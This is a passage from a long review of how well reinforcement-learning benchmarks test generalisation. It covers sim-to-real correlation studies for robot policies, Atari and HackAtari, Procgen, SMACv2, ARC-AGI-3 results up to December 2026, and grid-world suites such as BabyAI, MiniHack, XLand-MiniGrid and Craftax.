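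In the first task, the agent starts with a covered picture and uncovers it by moving a small window. At each step it guesses what the picture shows, and it loses 0.1 points for each wrong guess. In the second task, the agent moves across a street scene until it reaches a specified kind of object. The image collections already had separate training and test pictures, so both tasks could test generalisation properly. None of the three algorithms tested found the street object more than 40% of the time.

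Their third idea was to replace the black backgrounds of 16 Atari games with driving videos. Agents did much worse in many games and failed completely in some. In Amidar, two of the algorithms coped well with a background of random noise but did far worse with video. However, the training and test backgrounds came from the same 840 videos, so the scores show how hard it was to learn in front of a distracting background, not how well agents handled new ones.

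Zhang and colleagues also put videos behind simulated robots that agents controlled from camera images, and this made surprisingly little difference. To find out why, they replaced the entire image with random noise. Two algorithms still learned policies as good as before, which means the agents were repeating a routine of movements without using the image. Realistic images therefore cannot make a test harder when an agent can do the task without using them.

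Adding real data also did little to improve any of the four kinds of realism. Playing Atari over a video of a motorway has no practical use, and the video doesn't affect how the game works. Zhang and colleagues left open how to bring real data into the dynamics.

### Comparing simulated and real scores

A simulator's dynamics can be wrong in ways that hardly matter for choosing a policy. Researchers can test for the errors that do matter by running the same policies in the simulator and on a real machine. They usually summarise the agreement with one or more of these measures:

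- Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line. It is 1 for a perfect line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. For simulated scores x and real scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ, r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²].
- Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks.
- Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, one finds all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. MMRV is the average of these differences, so 0 is best.

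Here are invented success rates for four cart policies:

| Policy | Real | Simulated | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| C | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98, although the simulated rates are 10 to 30 points too low. The simulator's only ranking mistake is putting C above B. This lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.8, but the MMRV is only 0.025 because B and C are nearly equal in reality.

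Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain why an inaccurate simulator can still rank policies well. Let J(π) be a policy's real expected return and Ĵ(π) the simulated one, and let e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) be the error. For two policies π and μ,

[Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] − [J(π) − J(μ)] = e(π) − e(μ)

Any error that two policies share cancels out when they are compared. In the example, the simulator underestimates A and B by the same amount, so it gets the difference between them exactly right. But it underestimates B by 10 points more than C, which is enough to reverse a real difference of 5 points.

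### The Habitat experiment

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether the results of a navigation contest in the Habitat simulator would hold on a real robot. They trained nine agents by reinforcement learning in 72 scanned indoor environments. They then arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout into the simulator. Each agent made 45 trips in the room, controlling a wheeled robot, and 45 in the simulated copy. None of the agents had encountered the room in training.

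The researchers compared success rates and also a path score, which gives a successful agent more credit for a shorter route:

| Simulator settings | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of path scores | Pairs of agents in the wrong order by path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2019 contest | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| After tuning | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

With the contest settings, all but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated trip, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, as characters do in many video games, and the agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped whenever it touched something. One agent's simulated path score was 0.69 with sliding and 0.42 without it, which was close to its real score of 0.44.

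To tune the simulator, Kadian and colleagues tried it with and without sliding and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error, even though real robots do move imprecisely and the error model came from measurements. They suggest that the error model didn't match the conditions in their room. Making one part of a simulator more lifelike therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions.

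They chose the best of the 22 combinations using the same nine agents and the same room that produced the final correlations, so the tuned figures are probably optimistic. Tests with new agents or rooms would show by how much. The case for removing sliding is stronger because it has a physical reason. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later found that simulations also predicted real results better when they matched the real experiment's conditions, such as the number of training demonstrations.

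### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies are mostly about robot arms that follow written instructions, and many of the policies were trained by copying human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The comparison works the same way for these policies, but agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator have more opportunity to exploit its flaws, as they did in Habitat.

Some of the studies replace the hand-built simulator with a learned world model that generates video showing the results of the robot's actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) checked such a model against more than 1,600 real trials. Under normal conditions, the model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

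To test generalisation, the team then used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or give the robot an unfamiliar object to handle, and they recreated these changes in the real world. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would lower its success rate the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, over just a handful of conditions. The generated videos also helped explain failures. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

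In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the policy likewise responds to images from a world model, which then generates the result of each action. The paper compares eight policies' scores in the world model with their results on RoboArena, a large set of real-robot tests. A language model that can interpret video scored each attempt from 0 to 5, so a policy could get partial credit if, for example, an object vanished from the video halfway through. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation for six policies, but there the world model received the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to the model's mistakes.

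*PlayWorld* (2026) also tests a learned world model, while *MolmoSpaces* (2026), *WorldComposer* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) test simulated scenes. These are the Pearson correlations with real robots:

| Source | Type of evaluator | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | World model | Eight policies | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | Six policies | 0.983 |
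| *PlayWorld* | World model | Policies with varied success rates | 0.877 |
| Gemini Robotics Team | World model | One policy under different changes | 0.86 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Simulator | Policies that pick up objects | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | Simulator | Four types of policy at several levels of generalisation | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | Simulator | One policy on general handling tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | Simulator | The same policy on all tasks | 0.74 |

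The figures are much higher than Habitat's original 0.18, but they can't be used to rank the evaluators. A correlation across tasks measures whether the tasks that are harder in simulation are also harder in reality, while a correlation across policies measures whether the policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ greatly in quality.

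A fairer comparison comes from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tests the same five policies in three simulators and on real robots. The researchers made four kinds of change: to the visual conditions, the wording of the instruction, the layout and the objects that the robot had to handle. For each policy, they calculated the relative harm of a change d as

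Sensitivity = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_d is the success rate under that change, and S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the four kinds. The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. These are the averages over the policies:

| Where | Visual conditions | Wording | Layout | New objects | Average correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
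| Real robots | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | – |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.785 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.725 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested | 0.402 |

REALM and VLA-Arena have similar correlations, but they would lead to different conclusions about generalisation. In VLA-Arena, new layouts appear to be the main weakness, but the real robots had more trouble with new objects. VLA-Arena's average correlation also hides a wide gap between changes in wording (0.987) and visual changes (0.241).

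Training the policies a little more in REALM raised its average correlation to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM reproduced the real pattern of weaknesses less well than with none, perhaps because the policies had begun to overfit to the simulator.

Even the real scores are uncertain, because each policy had five attempts per task for each kind of change, or 45 across the nine tasks. For a policy that succeeds half the time, that gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily reverse the ranking of policies of similar quality.

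### What a high correlation can hide

A user who wants to deploy one policy cares less about the whole ranking than about the top of it. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies by reinforcement learning for each of two simulated robots, ranked them with a learned world model, and compared the result with a ranking from a standard simulator, not a real robot. For the walking robot, the two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.80. But when Ariq and Ahmad picked the policy with the highest predicted score, the loss from not choosing the best one rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. With more candidates, the model is more likely to greatly overestimate one of them. This problem didn't arise for the running robot, where the ranking was almost perfect.

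Rankings can also be wrong for new policies. When Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies for each robot a little further inside the world model, the policies' average return in the reference simulator fell. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. For this reason, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a policy can deliberately exploit the model's mistakes. Policies can also be misranked without further training. In one experiment in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models reversed the real order of two well-known robot policies.

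Two evaluations can agree on how often a policy fails but not on why. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares world models with a simulator and separates planning failures from execution failures. The world model that best matched the simulator's success rates correlated with them at 0.597, but the correlation was only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. In *X2Real*, a policy put a spoon into a bowl in every real attempt and 80% of simulated ones, but its way of doing so differed between the two.

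Most importantly, these correlations test how realistic the dynamics and images are, but not how realistic the choice of task or contexts is. Even if Habitat had perfectly predicted the robot's performance in a room full of cardboard boxes, that would not show how often real homes resemble that room.

### The case for simple benchmarks

Some researchers would rather not require realism, partly because of the time and money it takes. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours to test nine agents on the real robot, with a person watching throughout, while the simulated tests took less than a minute. Zhang and colleagues add that other groups can rarely repeat experiments on physical systems, because the equipment is expensive and hard to share.

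Simple tasks also make it easier to isolate causes, which is why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted to reproduce real difficulties in a simplified setting. They added one difficulty at a time and found that agents generally tolerated long delays in rewards much better than delays in actions or observations. On a real machine, all of these delays might occur together, along with noise and wear, making their separate effects harder to identify.

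Realistic scenery does not protect a benchmark against shortcuts or saturation, the usual objections to simple benchmarks. A benchmark saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between agents. Habitat had both problems despite its scans of real buildings. The simulated robots that ignored their cameras were clearly using a shortcut, as was the StarCraft policy that used only the time step. A better safeguard against shortcuts is to remove information that the task is supposed to require, as Zhang and colleagues did with random noise, and see whether the score falls.

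A claim about a particular warehouse needs evidence from that warehouse, but not necessarily a full set of real trials for every policy. Ariq and Ahmad used a few trials in their reference simulator to correct the world model's predictions. For the walking robot, this chose better policies than direct trials alone when they had 16 or 32 episodes in total. With 64 episodes, direct trials alone did better.

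## How do video-game suites measure up?

Video games are rarely realistic and their tasks have little practical use, but they can test generalisation well if the training and test contexts differ in known ways and the agent has to cope with missing information. The older suites mostly lack both features, so researchers have modified or replaced them.

### Atari and memorised moves

The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers usually train an agent on one game and report its score in the same game. The console had no source of randomness, so each game begins in the same state and a given series of moves nearly always has the same result. Each game therefore amounts to a single context, and a policy can do well in it without using the screen image.

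*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute records the sequences of moves it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally makes a random move to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is called sticky actions. In every frame, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. Agents often hold each action for four frames, so the chance that a new action never takes effect is only 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for such small delays, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. These are average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen:

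| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions randomly repeat the agent's previous action, which shows whether the agent responds to what it sees. They don't test the agent in a new context, because the repeats happen within an episode and follow the same rule in training and testing.

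Machado and colleagues also gave researchers access to the console's original switches for game mode and difficulty, which can change how a game works or add new actions. An agent can therefore train in one mode and be tested in another. This is an out-of-distribution test, but it allows only the variations that the games' designers included. A lower score in a harder mode is also difficult to interpret, since even a player who fully understood the game might do worse.

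In the Atari games, nearly everything an agent needs to know is visible on screen. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but agents usually receive the last few frames together and seldom need to remember anything older.

### What happens when a game gets easier?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid the difficulty problem by testing agents mainly on easier versions of games. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game is running, and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

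In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. One variation holds the opponent still while the ball is flying towards the agent. The agent's task is the same, but it can no longer use the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height.

The agents had trained for 200 million frames, which is more than a month of continuous play at normal speed. They then played 15 changed games without further training. For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from the agents' results in each version:

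| Players | Result in the 15 changed games |
|---|---|
| People | Better in 13, slightly worse in one, clearly worse in one |
| IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels | Lost more than half its score in 10 |
| Other agents that learn from pixels | Generally lost more than IMPALA |
| SCoBots, which receives a list of objects and uses decision trees | Lost less than 30% in nine |

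Agents that received lists of objects instead of pixels coped well with new colours, but most still failed when the rules changed. People did clearly worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. They may have been tired or may have learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail in general. But all the agents did worse on average across a broader set of about 30 variations too. The people could also keep learning during their last 15 minutes, while the agents couldn't. That might explain some of the people's improvement, but not why the agents got worse at easier games.

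On the broader set, IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert human players, despite its losses. An agent can therefore have a superhuman score and still adapt badly.

### Procgen and its hidden settings

Procgen replaces Atari's fixed games with 16 games that generate new levels. To show what this adds, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent moved on only after completing the current level, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the same kinds of levels came in a random order.

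In the main experiment, the training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels often raised the training score too. Cobbe and colleagues think that easier levels helped the agents learn skills they needed for harder ones.

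Procgen's hard version uses 500 training levels instead of the standard 200, and 200 million steps instead of 25 million. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO, the usual learning algorithm, has significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games. But Keshari's agents had almost no gap in CoinRun, because they did poorly on all levels.

Procgen has a useful safeguard against misreading such results. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent whose observations were blanked out and used its score as the minimum, R_min. They then rescale each return R as

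Normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_max is roughly the best achievable score. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an agent can earn half the maximum without seeing anything. Keshari's agents earned 5.72 on new levels, a normalised return of just 0.14.

In the standard games, agents with a recurrent network performed about as well as those without one, except in Jumper, where a rabbit searches a large level for a carrot and the recurrent agents did better. The variants that require memory are harder versions of CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, Miner, Jumper, Maze and Heist. All seven have larger worlds, and four also restrict the agent's view to a small area around it, which their standard versions do not.

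However, researchers can't choose what changes between levels in Procgen. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) lets them set more than 200 parameters, including the number of lanes in a road-crossing game, the player's speed and the size of the visible area. They could train an agent on roads with up to three lanes, then test it on roads with five. Each step takes only about 10% longer than in Procgen.

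C-Procgen also shows that training on easy levels and testing on hard ones is an imperfect out-of-distribution test, because some levels in the easy mode are harder than some in the hard mode. But Tan and colleagues provide no standard protocol, and they acknowledge that studies with different settings will be hard to compare.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition that used a different safeguard. The organisers evaluated submissions on four unreleased games as well as the 16 public ones, which helps to detect algorithms tuned to the public games.

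### StarCraft battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, consists of 14 battles against the game's built-in opponent. Each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. Each battle starts with the same units in the same places every time, so a fixed list of actions can work almost as well as a policy that reacts to the enemy.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this by training policies that received only the time step and the identity of their unit. In some battles, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations. In all but four battles, at least one of the two algorithms tested produced a good policy this way.

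The policies did get a little information about where enemies were. At each step, the game gave them a list of allowed actions, which included attacking an enemy only if that enemy was within range. A second experiment supports the main conclusion without relying on policies. Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the battle from a network and trained it to reproduce another agent team's estimates of future reward. The time step was enough to keep the error below 10% in all but two battles.

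SMACv2 makes three changes:

- Each episode draws the types of unit at random.
- The units start in random places, either on opposite sides or with the agents surrounded.
- Units have more realistic differences in how far they can see and shoot.

After 10 million training steps, the best algorithms won roughly half their battles against teams of the same size. They rarely won when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. A policy that saw only the time step could not learn to play well in any of the new battles.

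The standard test draws battles from the same distribution as training. Researchers can also supply their own distributions of unit types and starting positions for other tests.

Random starts force agents to use their observations, but the information hidden from them may still be unimportant. Units can see further than they can shoot, so each one can usually just attack an enemy it sees. Ellis and colleagues argue that partial observability is meaningful in a team game only if one agent sees something that another needs and cannot work out for itself.

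In a harder version of the battles, the first unit to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each other unit has a fixed probability p of being able to see that enemy during the rest of the episode. This version also removes the list of allowed actions. Agents came close to solving some of the battles with p = 1, but struggled with p = 0 and did little better with p = 0.5. Since the rules are otherwise the same, the difference directly shows how much the missing information reduces performance.

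### Do the IntersectionZoo marks hold up?

Jayawardana and colleagues gave Google Research Football a full mark for realism, which is hard to justify. People play football, but nobody needs software that can win a simulated match. The researchers also gave SMACv2 no mark for realism in the same table.

The football game's other marks are also puzzling, because it gets full marks for both observed and unobserved context features but none for variation in states, observations, transitions or rewards. A context feature has to vary something, or it wouldn't distinguish one context from another. Ellis and colleagues also describe the game as assuming fully observable states, so the mark for unobserved features is not evidence that agents lack information.

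The marks for Atari seem too harsh. The table gives Atari no credit for out-of-distribution testing, even though it cites Machado and colleagues, whose paper introduced the game modes that make such testing possible. A partial mark would be fairer, since Jayawardana and colleagues also considered whether a benchmark could be adapted.

SMACv2's marks fit its design much better. It gets full credit for in-distribution testing and for letting researchers choose the context distribution, and partial credit for out-of-distribution testing. Procgen gets no credit for letting researchers choose the distribution, which is fair for the original suite but not for C-Procgen.

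### Games with secret rules

A newer kind of test uses games that the agent has never encountered. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. The designers also wanted every game to differ from the rest, so they compared the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of separate programs for each. They considered the games too similar if the single program was at least 50% shorter.

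*Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for a competition. It also gives the scoring formula. Suppose a game has L levels and the agent completes the first k. If h_l is the number of actions in the human baseline for level l, and a_l is the agent's number, the score is the smaller of

(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + L)

and

Σ l × min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / (1 + … + L), with the sum over completed levels

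A very low score can mean either that the agent fails or that it succeeds slowly. In a game with six levels whose weights add up to 21, an agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that completes all six levels but needs twice as many actions as the human scores only 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The figures below for March and July come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

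| Month in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra with its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the competition | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra with its reasoning preserved | 100% |

The two September results used different reasoning settings as well as different software. At the same "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Memory matters because the rules are hidden, and an agent that forgets what it has discovered must work it out again.

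Memory can also be stored in ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that writes down confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training its network on the test games.

ARC-AGI-3 requires broader generalisation than Procgen, because the rules and goals change as well as the levels. But it has no defined set of training contexts, so nobody can calculate an ordinary generalisation gap or say exactly how new the games are to a model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. That difference could come from familiarity with the public games, or the semi-private ones could be harder.

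When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on its older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen many such puzzles in training. Private games protect against memorised answers, but a model could still have practised on similar games.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The best models now score at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserves their reasoning, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. It can still separate weaker systems, such as those in the competition, which had to run offline on limited hardware.

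### What games do well

Games offer a lot of variety with little computation. HackAtari's changes barely slow the original games, and the ARC-AGI-3 team required its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. Researchers can therefore use thousands of levels and repeat training runs, which would be much harder with physical robots.

Human players are also easy to find for comparison. Blüml and colleagues needed less than an hour from each participant and required no special expertise. A similar comparison on a dam-control task would need people who know how to operate a dam.

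Scores are usually clear, though a high score doesn't always mean that an agent is doing what the designers intended. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore the main goal. Another advantage of Atari games is that their designers weren't trying to make any learning algorithm look good.

None of the suites has a convincing basis in a real task. They differ more on the other criteria:

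| Suite | Control of contexts | Does missing information matter? | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Game modes and difficulty levels | Little, with several frames | No | Between modes |
| HackAtari | More than 224 ready-made changes | Little, as in Atari | No | Yes |
| Procgen | Seed and difficulty mode | Little, except in memory variants | Yes | Only roughly, from easy to hard |
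| C-Procgen | More than 200 parameters | Adjustable | Yes | Yes, but no standard protocol |
| SMAC | Choice of 14 fixed battles | Little | No | No |
| SMACv2 | Unit types and starting positions | Yes, in the harder version | Yes | With custom distributions |
| Google Research Football | No mark from Jayawardana and colleagues | Little, if states are fully observable | No mark | No mark |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Fixed games made by hand | Yes, rules and goals are hidden | No defined training set | New games, but unknown distance from training |

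## How do grid-world suites measure up?

When an agent fails on a new Procgen level, it may have misread the image or made a bad decision. Grid worlds mostly remove the risk of misreading. The agent moves from square to square on a flat board and, instead of an image, usually receives a code for what is on each nearby square, such as a red door. None of these suites simulates a job that people need done, so their value depends on the other criteria.

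### MiniGrid and BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the MiniGrid environment for research on agents that follow instructions. A MiniGrid board can contain walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes and lava, and the agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch in front of it. BabyAI adds instructions such as "open the door on your left", written in a small subset of English with 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible sentences. Each of its 19 "levels" is a family of tasks. Every episode has its own instruction and starting layout, which together form the context. The agent receives the instruction, so the goal can change between episodes without the agent having to guess it.

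Most MiniGrid tasks generate a new room for every episode, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) explains. Kirk and colleagues class MiniGrid as purely seed-based, but researchers have some control over the difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) notes that they can set the grid size and the number of rooms and objects. Training in four rooms and testing in nine would be a rough test of extrapolation. BabyAI allows more precise tests, because a researcher can hold out one combination, such as putting a key next to a box, and check that no training instruction contained it.

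Researchers more often hold out a few seeds, which tests little beyond memorisation. The test levels contain the same kinds of objects in the same proportions as the training levels, and there are so many training levels that most test levels closely resemble at least one of them. The score therefore mainly reflects how well the algorithm learned the task.

In a small room, a new seed may not produce a new starting state. In BabyAI's simplest level, the agent has to reach the only object in a six-by-six room. The agent can start on any of 36 squares, facing any of four directions. The object can be any of 18 kinds (three shapes in six colours), on any of the other 35 squares. That makes at most 36 × 4 × 35 × 18 = 90,720 starting states. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent on a million demonstrations of this level, or about 11 per starting state. It succeeded in all 512 validation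 episodes, but if all starting states are equally likely, it had almost certainly trained on nearly all of the starting states it was tested on.

On the hardest level, which has a maze of nine rooms and far more possible starts, the agent succeeded in 77% of validation episodes. Without a success rate for the training episodes, we can't tell whether it had failed to learn the task or failed to generalise.

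### NetHack and MiniHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player descends through about fifty floors, fetches an amulet and must then "ascend" to win. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues note in *Craftax* (2024) that people typically need years of practice to finish it. The NetHack Learning Environment turns the game into a benchmark in which a seed determines the dungeon.

Testing on held-out seeds can show whether an agent plays NetHack well in general but, as with Procgen, it can't show which kind of change makes the agent fail. Kirk and colleagues also think it is unreasonable to expect a standard agent trained on a single NetHack level to handle very different ones, where it may meet completely unfamiliar things.

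Jayawardana and colleagues give NetHack a full mark for out-of-distribution testing but no mark for letting researchers supply their own context distribution. These marks are hard to reconcile, because a researcher would have to sort the dungeons or change the game to create a different test distribution.

MiniHack uses NetHack's rules in much smaller levels, which researchers can write in a description language. For example, a researcher could fix the walls and a locked door, set the number of monsters and let the game place them at random. Training with one to three monsters and testing with five would then test extrapolation in one factor. But Kirk and colleagues report that researchers commonly test MiniHack agents on held-out seeds too, so a MiniHack score may not come from such a controlled test.

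They recommend both suites over visually complex ones for research on non-visual generalisation, mainly because the games are complicated enough to test many kinds of generalisation without requiring computation for images. They add that many real applications, such as recommender systems, need no visual processing. An agent still has to learn useful internal representations because it meets so many kinds of objects and situations.

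Training can be much faster when agents receive codes instead of images. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) trained grid-world agents using codes at about a million steps per second on one graphics processor. With images, the speed fell to about 20,000, partly because the processor's memory could hold fewer copies of the environment at once.

The BALROG benchmark uses tasks from BabyAI, MiniHack and NetHack to test language models. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, each model attempts each task between 5 and 25 times with different seeds. If a model succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate on a task is about 22 percentage points with five attempts and 10 with 25. A language model may also have been trained on NetHack guides, in which case a new seed doesn't test how it handles an unfamiliar game.

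### XLand-MiniGrid

XLand-MiniGrid changes the rules and the goal as well as the layout. In one of its tasks, the agent has to place a red circle next to a green one, but the board starts without a red circle. One appears only if the agent puts a blue pyramid next to a purple square. If the purple square ends up next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes impossible until the next trial. The agent normally sees neither the rules nor the goal, so it has to discover them by experiment.

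Nikulin and colleagues provide ready-made sets of up to three million such tasks, some with as many as 18 rules. The software runs the environment and the learning algorithm on the same graphics processor, which avoids slow data transfers. With several processors, training reached almost six million steps per second. At that speed, a trillion steps would take about two days.

In the main experiments, an agent with a recurrent network gets 25 trials at each task. The objects move between trials while the rules and goal stay the same, so the score largely measures how quickly the agent works out the task. A strict zero-shot score would count only the first trial, when the agent doesn't yet know what it is supposed to do.

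Nikulin and colleagues recommend reporting the 20th percentile, the score that a fifth of the tasks fall below, because easy tasks dominate the average. The agents did poorly by this measure. Even after a trillion training steps, they scored well below the best possible on the most varied set of a million tasks.

In a test of generalisation, agents trained without some types of goal were tested on 4,096 tasks with those goals. A large generalisation gap remained on every set of tasks, including the simplest. Kirk and colleagues expect new categories, such as new types of goal, to be the hardest kind of change, so this result doesn't show how agents would cope with new combinations of familiar goals and rules.

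Another experiment comes closer to zero-shot transfer, because the agent could see the rules and the goal. The agent trained on 65,536 tasks and was tested on 1,024 new ones from the same set. It could solve simple new tasks, though not in the most efficient way. However, its 20th-percentile score was near zero, so hidden rules can't be the only reason agents struggle with XLand-MiniGrid.

### Crafter and Craftax

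The survival game Crafter, a version of which appears in POBAX, has 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. Danijar Hafner proposed it partly as a test of strong generalisation, but the standard protocol has no separate test set. As *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* explains, success rates come from all training episodes in the first million steps. Each episode has a new world, so an agent gains little by memorising one. But this also means there is no fixed set of training worlds to compare with new ones, and the score mostly shows how quickly the agent learns.

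Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster. When trained for a billion steps instead of a million, the standard algorithm PPO earned 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes on one graphics processor. They concluded that the game had become too easy and built a harder one, Craftax, with nine floors, 65 achievements and 19 kinds of creature. Craftax shuffles which potion colour has which effect every episode, so the agent has to try the potions and remember the results.

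Craftax tests are in-distribution. In one experiment, Matthews and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training worlds and tested the agents on 20 ordinary ones. One method edited its training worlds by swapping squares at random. Its agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes in the edited worlds but only 7% in ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the edited worlds were easier, perhaps because they had more resources near the start, so the gap may not reflect a serious failure to generalise.

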